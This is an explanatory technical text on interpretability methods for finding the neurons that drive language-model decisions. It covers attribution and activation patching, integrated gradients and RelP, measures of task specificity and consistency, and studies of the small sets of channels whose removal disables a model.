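A task such as grammatical agreement doesn't correspond to any single token a language model could choose, so researchers have to construct a decision before they can ask which neurons drive it.

### From a task to a measurable decision

Most researchers identify the neurons that drive a language model's decision by using paired prompts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies subject–verb agreement with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Changing "key" to "keys" changes the correct next word from "is" to "are". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would get the plural prompt wrong.

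The quantity of interest is again the difference between the two answers' logits:

$$Q = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}$$

Yao and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the same number. $Q$ should be positive on the plural prompt and negative on the singular one. They count a pair as correct only if the model gets both prompts right. This matters because their models always preferred the singular verb early in training, and a model that does this gets half of the individual prompts right but none of the pairs.

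*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that the two prompts must have the same number of tokens because the methods compare activations position by position. This is easy to arrange for agreement tasks but harder for open-ended ones.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is ablation with a replacement value from the paired prompt. One runs the model on the partner prompt $x'$ and records its activations. One then runs it on the original prompt $x$, swaps in the partner's activation for one neuron, and lets the later layers respond. The effect of neuron $j$ is

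$$E_j = Q(x) - Q\big(x;\ h_j \leftarrow h_j(x')\big)$$

If $x$ is the plural prompt and the neuron encodes the subject's number, the swap should move $Q$ towards "is", so the effect is positive.

Each neuron needs its own forward pass, so a complete search is as impractical as removing every neuron in turn.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with the linear estimate from the section on sensitivity:

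$$E_j \approx \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{x}$$

It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated effects of connections between model components with the effects measured by activation patching and found a fairly weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For one badly overestimated connection, the effect levelled off as the activation approached its value on the partner prompt, so extrapolating from the initial slope overstated the total change.

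Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. If $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $Q$, the leading error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta$$

Doubling the difference between the two activations therefore roughly quadruples the error. The curvature of the neuron's own nonlinearity had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (0.04), and using the neuron's curvature alone to correct the error made the estimates far worse.

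Saturated attention is one source of such errors. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, so they barely respond to small changes when one token already receives nearly all the attention. *AtP* (2024) shows that attribution patching then misses important components. It fixes this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the layers after them.

An attribution score estimates the effect of one particular replacement value. *FlyHack* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of removing each connection in a vision model whose wiring follows a mapped nervous system. Important connections ranked highly whichever replacement value the test used, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the value they were built for.

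### Integrating between the two prompts

As with a baseline input, one can collect gradients along the way from the partner to the original prompt instead of using a single gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (h_j - h_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Q}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{h' + \alpha(h - h')} d\alpha$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on the two prompts. With $n$ steps, this takes about $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes, plus the two runs that record the activations. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that attribution patching is the same method with a single step.

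The four-neuron network shows how much the choice of method matters. The original input gives $h = (6, 4, 10, 1)$ as before, with $m = 4$, and its partner gives $h' = (0, 0, 10, 1)$, with $m = 0$. The scores should explain the difference of 4 in $m$.

| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, starting from the original input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
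| Activation patching, starting from the partner | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the original input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the partner | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Integration, all neurons together | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At the original input, $h_1$ and $h_2$ score zero because they are redundant, as they did with single removals and plain gradients. At the partner, both gradients are 1, so the scores are 6 and 4. The 6 is too high because raising $h_1$ from 0 to 6 increases $m$ by only 4 before it reaches the cap. Moving all the neurons together gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ the same scores as conductance did, and the total is correct.

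Moving one neuron at a time can correct errors in the linear estimate but, as with a zero baseline, can't reveal redundancy.

Zhang and Wang used this single-component form for attention heads, and compared it with their own correction. The correction adds the second-order term and recomputes it at several points between the two activations. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

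| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integration, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1% | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | Too slow | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | Too slow | 48.7% |

Both methods nearly eliminate the error on the Mary and John task but help much less with factual recall. In theory, integrating along one head's path gives its exact effect if the steps are small enough. The 40% error that remains on factual recall suggests that ten steps are too few for that task, or that the score and the test differ in some other way.

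For MLP neurons read after the nonlinearity, a single second-order correction reduced the error by only 2–7%, compared with 72–90% for attention heads. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that these neurons' effects are already close to linear. But the correction assumes a smooth network, so the small improvement could also mean that the errors come from sharp changes that second derivatives don't capture. In the four-neuron network, for example, all the curvature is at the cap, so the second derivatives are zero at both inputs and the correction would leave the estimate of 6 unchanged.

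### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the cost of attribution patching but changes the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho_j$ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_j = \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\,\rho_j$$

One obtains $\rho_j$ by running the model normally and then backpropagating as if parts of its nonlinear operations were constants:

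| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, $x_i / r$ | Hold the divisor $r$ fixed |
| SiLU nonlinearity, $x\,\sigma(x)$ | Hold the multiplier $\sigma(x)$ fixed |
| Attention, $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | Hold the attention weights $A_k$ fixed |
| Product in a gated MLP, $u v$ | Halve the gradient for both $u$ and $v$ |

Many recent language models use SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. At $x = -2$, the multiplier is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. Setting $x$ to zero would raise the output to 0, so $x$ contributes −0.24. The true gradient at this point is about −0.09, and multiplying it by −2 gives an estimate of 0.18, which has the wrong sign. With the multiplier frozen, the slope is 0.12 and the estimate is −0.24, which equals the actual contribution.

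The half rule prevents double counting. Suppose $u = 3$ and $v = 2$, so the product is 6. The gradient with respect to $u$ is 2 and the gradient with respect to $v$ is 3, so multiplying each value by its gradient gives 6 both times, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients attributes 3 to each factor, and the total then equals the product, 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs from the Mary and John task. For the outputs of whole MLPs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs. For individual neurons, the main evidence comes from Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with learned features. As described earlier, they found that RelP needed fewer neurons than integration to reproduce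 agreement.

RelP does not solve saturation in general. Freezing a ReLU's multiplier, which is 0 or 1, leaves its gradient unchanged, so RelP at the original input still gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ scores of 0. Because RelP also freezes the attention weights, it gives no credit to a neuron that affects the answer only by changing which token a later head attends to. *Matryoshka attribution* describes a variant that counts this effect, but its scores no longer add up to the same total in every layer.

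### Agreement in a small language model

Yao and colleagues used RelP to follow agreement through the training of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They ranked neurons on 400 pairs, then tested the highest-ranked ones on 192 others. One test replaced activations with their means and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb disappeared. The other swapped in the partner's activations and measured how far the preference moved towards the partner's:

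$$\text{swap effect} = \frac{Q(x) - Q(x;\ C \leftarrow x')}{Q(x) - Q(x')}$$

$C$ is the set of components they changed, and a value of 1 means the swap has the same effect as changing the subject itself. They call this sufficiency, but it is a weaker requirement than performing the task with the chosen components alone, because the rest of the model stays intact.

In the final model, they reduced the main route for agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, and the head carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons act. Replacing these components with their means removed 78% of the preference, and the swap effect was 83%. The head alone accounted for 67% and 68%, so the neurons added 11 and 15 percentage points. The set also worked on other sentence structures and on sentences from Wikipedia, with swap effects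 of 78% to 89%.

To check that the result was not an artifact of RelP's approximations, Yao and colleagues also scored the neurons by integration in eight steps. The two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons at the final checkpoint, and all 18 neurons in the final set were in the top 35 of both rankings. This close agreement was for one model on one kind of sentence, and Li and Subramani found much less overlap between the two methods across six tasks.

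The number of neurons involved also changed during training, while the behaviour stayed similar. Early on, after 2,000 steps, Yao and colleagues needed about 555 of the top-ranked subject neurons to reach 50% on both tests. By the end they needed about 31, although accuracy had fallen only from 99.0% to 94.8%.

### What the contrast hides

In the four-neuron example, $h_3$ and $h_4$ score zero with every method because each has the same activation on both inputs. Yet $h_3$ adds 1 to $m$ on both inputs, and $h_4$ subtracts 1. The scores measure contributions to the difference between the two outputs, so they omit any contribution that is the same on both inputs.

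In an agreement pair, a neuron that detects that a verb should come next may have the same activation after "key" and "keys", so its activation difference is zero. It may also raise the logits of "is" and "are" equally, so it has no effect on $Q$. In either case the method would miss such neurons, even though the model could not complete the sentence without them. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) treats missing them as an advantage, since its contrasts give less weight to general reading comprehension and answer formatting and more to components specific to the property under study.

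Using zero as the reference instead of the partner prompt recovers some of the hidden neurons. RelP then multiplies $\rho_j$ by the whole activation, which takes one forward and one backward pass. In the small network, $h_3$ and $h_4$ now score 1 and −1.

In Pythia-1B, though, the two forms of RelP put the same neurons in the top 50, in the same order. This is probably because Yao and colleagues average over both directions of each pair, which preserves the contrast between the prompts even when the formula omits the partner. A neuron that always favours "are" by the same amount gets a positive score on plural prompts and an equally large negative score on singular ones, so its average score is zero even with a zero reference.

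The choice of partner prompt determines what the contrast isolates. Changing "keys" to "key" isolates grammatical number, whereas changing "keys" to "doors" isolates the identity of the noun. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tested several kinds of partner for the same task in a protein language model. Every kind recovered the same core components, but some produced larger sets than others.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates for the same task lead models to use different components. In one case, the same intervention encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and singular verbs in another.

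### Scores without paired prompts

Several well-known methods look for task neurons without a partner prompt. The earliest of them, from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), looks for neurons that express a particular fact, such as the capital of a country. To score an MLP neuron, it raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and accumulates the gradients of the correct answer's probability along the way. It then keeps the neurons that most often score highly across prompts. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it.

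This work inspired attempts to edit or erase facts by changing a few neurons, but its evidence came from fill-in-the-blank sentences. The method also integrates over one neuron at a time, so two neurons that can each supply the same fact may both score zero.

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) moved from single facts to whole classification tasks. It places a short series of trained vectors, called a soft prompt, before the text and records each neuron's activation on them. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) sets out the scoring rule in three steps:

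1. Compute the neuron's mean activation on the training examples.
2. Measure how well an activation above or below this mean predicts the label.
3. Repeat with several separately trained soft prompts and keep the neurons that predict best overall.

Suppose a neuron's activation is above its mean for 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. Its predictivity is 0.9, as it would be if the pattern were reversed. *Finding Skill Neurons* concludes that highly predictive neurons encode task-specific skills and probably arise in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. However, predictivity resembles selectivity, so it cannot show that the model uses these neurons.

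### Neurons at the prompt's markers

Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, looked for neurons that affect one task much more than others. They gave Llama 2 7B five worked examples in each prompt and added noise to the model's internal signals at different tokens. The noise did the most damage at special tokens, the markers that separate the instructions, the user's text and the answers. Their score therefore uses only the model's loss $L_i$ at these tokens:

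$$\delta = \sum_{i \in \text{special tokens}} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial W_{\text{gate}}}$$

$W_{\text{gate}}$ contains the weights that feed the nonlinearity in a gated MLP. Song and colleagues select the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients, which is 17,613 neurons, and inhibit them by multiplying their activations by 0 or 0.05. The table shows average accuracy over eight tasks:

| Neurons inhibited | Accuracy on the target task | Accuracy on the other tasks |
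|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Random | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Largest gradients over all tokens | 36.1% | 39.8% |
| Largest gradients at special tokens | 13.8% | 26.8% |

The chosen neurons clearly matter more than random ones, and more for the target task than for others. But accuracy on the other tasks also fell by 30 points, so the neurons are only partly task-specific.

It is also unclear which ability the model lost. On sentiment analysis, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 3.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. In the examples Song and colleagues show, the inhibited model produced fluent but irrelevant text instead of a label. Neurons selected at the markers may help the model detect that a certain answer format is required, which would explain both the near-zero accuracy and the damage to other tasks. Comparing only the model's scores for the two labels would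 show whether it can still classify sentiment when it fails to answer in the right format.

Amplifying the neurons gave weaker results. The largest gain was about 5 points, on a cause-and-effect task, but average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 56.8% to 54.0%.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Most of these methods keep only the neurons that support a task. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* also looks for those that hinder it, the counterparts of $h_4$ in the small network. It turns each task into questions with four options and measures the probability of the correct option $c^*$ among the four:

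$$P(c^*) = \frac{e^{z_{c^*}}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}}$$

A neuron that raises the logits of all four letters equally leaves this probability unchanged. The method therefore contrasts answers, as paired prompts do, and excludes neurons that only help the model reply with a letter.

The method also corrects for lucky answers. A model that tends to choose A will often be right when the correct answer is A, and a neuron that contributes to this bias would look helpful. The method therefore presents each question three times with the options in different orders and adds up each neuron's integrated-gradient scores across the three versions. It discards neurons that rank among the most helpful for one question and the most harmful for another. In the evaluation, the model must answer at least two of the three versions correctly to get credit for understanding the question. Guessing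 would achieve this about 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a single question.

The interventions changed 100 neurons at a time, by setting them to zero or doubling their activations. To lower accuracy, they silenced helpful neurons and amplified harmful ones, and to raise it they did the reverse. The table shows the relative change in accuracy for LLaMA 2 7B, averaged over four tasks:

| Neurons changed | Decrease when lowering accuracy | Increase when raising accuracy |
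|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 42.1% | 14.3% |
| Harmful only | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| A mixture of both | 51.4% | 16.7% |

The same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Knowledge neurons, chosen using the same five training questions per task, lowered accuracy by 12.8% and raised it by 6.0%.

The mixture does better partly because the paper reports its best result across several proportions, from all helpful to all harmful neurons. The improvement from silencing harmful neurons is more convincing, since arbitrary damage rarely improves a model. The labels "helpful" and "harmful" apply only to a particular task, though, because the same neuron can help with one task and hinder another.

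## Task specificity and consistency in language models

The neurons that Song and colleagues selected for a task also mattered for other tasks. Calling a set of neurons "the addition neurons" implies specificity, meaning that removing them harms addition more than it harms other tasks. It also implies consistency, meaning that the model relies on the same neurons across addition problems.

### One property without the other

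Suppose a model needs a certain neuron to produce any sensible text. The neuron would matter in every addition problem, so it would be perfectly consistent. But removing it would ruin addition, translation and spelling equally, so we would learn nothing about how the model adds.

Suppose a model stored the capital of each country in a separate neuron. Removing all these neurons would harm only the model's answers to questions about capitals, so the set would be highly specific. But a question about France would depend on a different neuron from a question about Japan, so no neuron would recur across examples.

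Li and Subramani define a measure for each property. For each example $i$ of a task, they take the neurons with the highest attribution scores, usually the top 10%, and call this set $C_i$. The task's set $S_P$ contains every neuron that appears in at least a fraction $P$ of the examples' sets. Consistency is the average share of an example's set that the task's set covers:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

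For instance, suppose three examples give the neuron sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 7, 8, 9}. With $P$ = 50%, the task's set is {1, 2}. It covers 2/4, 2/4 and 1/4 of the three sets, so reuse is 42% on average. With $P$ = 100%, only neuron 1 qualifies and reuse falls to 25%.

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the set belonging to task $B$. The specificity gap compares the damage from the task's own set with the average damage from the sets of the other tasks:

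$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

$|T|$ is the number of tasks. If removing the addition neurons lowers the addition score by 50 points, and removing another task's neurons lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 30 points.

### Forty-six tasks in large models

Han and colleagues tested specificity in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. They chose these domains because each relies on a different network in the human brain. For each task, they added up each neuron's attribution patching scores over all the paired prompts and kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

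The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two tasks' top neurons as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the two sets are equal in size, tasks share about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. So even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. But 6% is still about 60 times what chance would produce, so some neurons may be general-purpose.

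Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by changing the top neurons for one task while the model worked on a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the paired prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The sets of neurons within each model were about the same size, so the number of neurons cannot explain the difference.

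| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. Some formal reasoning tasks are near duplicates, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If each domain had equal weight, the average would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy drops was not statistically significant.

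Replacing activations with those from the paired prompt also inflates the damage, because they carry evidence for the wrong answer. This pushes the model toward that answer as well as removing information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain drop for formal reasoning was 32.9 points with paired activations, but only 8.0 with means and 6.2 with zeros. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. Drops were still larger within domains than across them with means and zeros, which supports specificity. But their small size suggests that the models can often answer without these neurons.

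Specificity was also strongest among the highest-ranked neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.4 times as high when they kept the top 5%.

### Vocabulary and ability as explanations

Tasks in one domain tend to use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, for example, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. The neurons might therefore reflect the topic of a prompt rather than the reasoning it requires.

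To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that ranged from shared words to sentence embeddings (vectors that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of sentences). They then scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for one no better than chance. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Sentence embeddings scored 0.39, the highest of the four text measures, and shared words scored 0.12.

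In a regression, belonging to the same domain also predicted greater neuron overlap after accounting for the similarity of the prompts. The coefficient was 0.38 when controlling for shared words but only 0.14 when controlling for sentence embeddings. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain a good part of the pattern, but not all.

Han and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right answer on both prompts, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on the language tasks, but 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. It scored below chance on the reasoning tasks because it usually preferred the same answer on both prompts.

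Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant. The prompts alone therefore do not produce a clear division between the three kinds of reasoning.

This comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the standardised effect size was 0.37, about half the smallest value in the large models, 0.68. GPT-2 is also roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than those models, so its failure on the tasks is not the only difference. An early checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

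### Six tasks, one example at a time

Li and Subramani measured both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard sets of science questions from the ARC benchmark. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find the neurons and another 200 to measure the damage from setting those neurons to zero.

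They did the same for whole attention heads and whole MLPs. The table shows results for the top 10% of units per example and $P$ = 50%. "Integration" means integrated gradients between the paired prompts, computed in five steps.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | Integration | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
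| Neurons | Integration | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The larger components were consistent but hardly task-specific. Removing one task's components damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own components. The sets overlapped heavily, largely because they contained the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six tasks' sets, and 14 of these were whole MLPs. One of the other three was an attention head that mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about any task.

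Each task depended much more on its own set of neurons than on the sets of other tasks, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's set. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 85% of examples, almost none qualified.

A reuse of 4% is low, but far more than chance would produce. If each example's set were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. Removing the recurring neurons also lowered accuracy more than removing matched random neurons did. Averaged over models and tasks, the difference was about half the original accuracy.

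The specificity gap does not adjust for the number of neurons in each set. In Gemma 2 2B, integration found 173 recurring neurons for the hard science questions and 6,874 for the colour questions. Removing thousands of neurons may damage any task, so a task with a large set can look specific for that reason alone. Set size cannot explain the result for the science questions, however, because removing their 173 neurons reduced accuracy on them by more than half, while removing the other tasks' sets, all of them larger, reduced it by 26% to 31% on average.

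Consistency by itself can also be misleading. Li and Subramani tracked the larger components through the training of OLMo-2-1B, this time requiring a component to appear in 95% of examples. Reuse was highest near the start of training, at 44% to 67%. The model was still close to chance on most of the tasks at that point, so the recurring components cannot have been a reliable mechanism for those tasks.

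### Recurring neurons on the Mary and John task

Removing the recurring neurons did not change accuracy on the Mary and John task, unlike on the other tasks. One explanation is that these neurons process what all the examples share, such as the sentence template, while the choice of name depends on neurons that differ between prompts.

Li and Subramani found some evidence for this explanation using learned features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from the model. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features recurred across the prompts, and removing them left accuracy at 100%. But removing the top 10% of features for each prompt reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000.

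The second intervention removed many more features, roughly 1,100 to 3,100 per prompt, which may explain part of the difference. Removing the same number of features chosen for a different prompt would show how much the choice of features matters.

### Different methods find different neurons

Integration and RelP usually identified different neurons for the same task. The Jaccard overlap between their sets averaged 0.16, so two sets of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons. The two methods matched much more closely in Yao and colleagues' work on subject–verb agreement, probably because averaging scores over many pairs of one kind of sentence made the rankings more stable.

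The methods disagree on how many neurons recur as well as which ones. For the hard science questions in Qwen3-4B, integration found 276 recurring neurons and RelP found 1,902. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.15. Saturation also affects the two methods' scores differently, because Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradients at the paired prompt, whereas integration averages gradients over points between the two prompts.

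Despite the small overlap, removing either method's neurons did about the same damage on average. Most of the damage may come from removing the neurons that both methods select. Alternatively, the model may depend on many more neurons than either method finds. Removing the shared neurons and the rest of each set separately would help distinguish these explanations.

For whole heads and MLPs, the selected sets depended more on the method than on the task. Sets for the same task overlapped by 0.23 between the two methods, while sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 under integration. For neurons, the overlap between different tasks was close to zero, except between the two science-question tasks, so the sets still depended more on the task than on the method.

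### Whether the two studies conflict

Han and colleagues describe stable groups of neurons for each domain, while Li and Subramani report that few neurons recur even within one task. Both findings can be true, because a neuron's total score over a task does not show how many examples it contributes to.

Suppose neuron A scores 10 on one example and 0 on three others, while neuron B scores 2 on all four. Pooling the scores ranks A first, with a total of 10 to B's 8, even though A is important in only a quarter of the examples. With $P$ = 50%, Li and Subramani's rule would exclude A and keep B, if a score of 2 is high enough to enter each example's set.

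The top 0.1% of neurons for addition could therefore include many that each handle a few kinds of sum. Removing them all would damage addition, and other arithmetic tasks might use some of the same neurons. This would produce the specificity that Han and colleagues found without any consistency across examples.

Both studies find that sets of neurons are task-specific and that related tasks share more neurons. In the smaller models, neuron overlap was 0.35 to 0.56 between the two sets of science questions and at most 0.19 between any other pair of tasks.

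The numbers are hard to compare directly. Han and colleagues studied larger models, kept fewer neurons and scored them only at the last token of the prompt. They also tested whether the model ranked the right answer above one specified alternative, whereas Li and Subramani required the right answer to be the most probable next token. A model that still ranks the right answer above the alternative but starts its reply with some other word would pass the first test and fail the second.

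One could settle the question for large models by counting how many examples each of the top 0.1% of neurons contributes to. The answer probably depends on how narrow the task is. The small set of neurons that Yao and colleagues found for agreement carried over to other sentence structures, so neurons can be fairly consistent when every example requires nearly the same operation.

### Units whose loss breaks everything

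Some parts of a language model appear to be necessary for every task. Two studies from 2026 looked for them using a broader definition of "neuron" that includes any single output of an attention or MLP weight matrix. Such an output is called a "channel" here to avoid confusion with MLP neurons.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of channels whose removal disables a model. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked the channels by how much their activations changed on average. They then set channels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked and adding more until perplexity was at least ten times its original value.

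Removing between 3 and 45 channels was enough to disrupt each of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Removing three from Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. The reported rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude comes from Gemma-7B, although the abstract attributes it to a 72-billion-parameter model. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores on seven benchmarks fell to zero. When asked for the capital of France, two of these models produced only backslashes.

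Qin and colleagues found the same critical channels with different texts and in five languages, as long as the text had at least about ten tokens. Removing these channels also disabled other versions of the model that had been trained further in different ways. The channels are therefore highly consistent but not at all task-specific. Removing them would make a model fail an arithmetic test, but that would not show that they are specific to arithmetic.

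Most of them are also coordinates of an MLP's output after the projection, rather than MLP neurons in the usual sense. The paper also removed channels that feed the neurons of gated MLPs, which sets those neurons to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the ten highest-ranked of these channels raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 16.5, while removing 1,000 raised it to 498.

The critical channels are extremely redundant. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has four of them, the original perplexity was 17.9. Removing any one channel raised it to at most 18.5, removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

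The role of these channels is less clear. Qin and colleagues argue that they are not merely outliers in scale, because the results were the same at three levels of numerical precision. But this test only rules out rounding errors, since an unusually large activation would be large at any precision.

The scaling experiment is more informative. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the critical activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Reversing their signs raised it to 25.8, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. If the channels mainly carried detailed information in their exact values, reversing the signs should have raised perplexity more than it did. The result suggests that later layers depend mostly on the activations being large in magnitude.

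### Keystone channels

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected channels by activation size instead of sensitivity to noise. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and averaged each channel's absolute activation over the response. They kept the channels that were among the most active on all four prompts, then removed increasing numbers of them until the model failed.

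The resulting "keystone" sets contained between 22 and 11,483 channels, usually less than 0.2% of the total. Removing them reduced accuracy to zero on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual reasoning. Removing random sets of the same size usually did little damage, although one such removal in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 94% to 64%. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the resulting sets overlapped by an average of 74% to 97%, depending on the model.

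A model can score zero on a benchmark and still retain other abilities. After the removal, Qwen3-8B scored zero on a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing would give about 25%, so it had evidently stopped giving valid answers. Yet it could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on web text rose from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after the removal of random channels.

The two studies have several models in common, and their sets differ greatly in size:

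| Model | Critical channels | Keystone channels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 1,077 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 2,090 |

If a few channels can disable a model, most of the channels in a keystone set may be unnecessary for the collapse. The studies also used different definitions of failure, so the larger sets may partly reflect a stricter criterion. Testing subsets of the keystone channels, as Qin and colleagues did for the critical ones, would show how many are needed.

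The keystone channels seem to do more than supply a constant value. When Ji and colleagues replaced the channels' activations in Llama-3.1-8B with either their average over a response or their value at the first generated token, accuracy still fell to zero. This is surprising because the same channels varied relatively little from token to token. The researchers measured this variation only over generated tokens, so one possible explanation is that the channels take very different values while the model processes the prompt.

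Ji and colleagues also trained only the weights in the keystone channels on 10,000 maths problems. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 29% to 50%, compared with 45% when they trained every weight. Training general-purpose channels can therefore be an effective way to improve performance on one task, so such an improvement is poor evidence that the channels are specific to that task.

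### Separating general neurons from task neurons

Paired prompts filter out general neurons that respond equally to both prompts. But a general neuron whose activation differs between the prompts can still score highly, so one also needs to measure the damage to other tasks.

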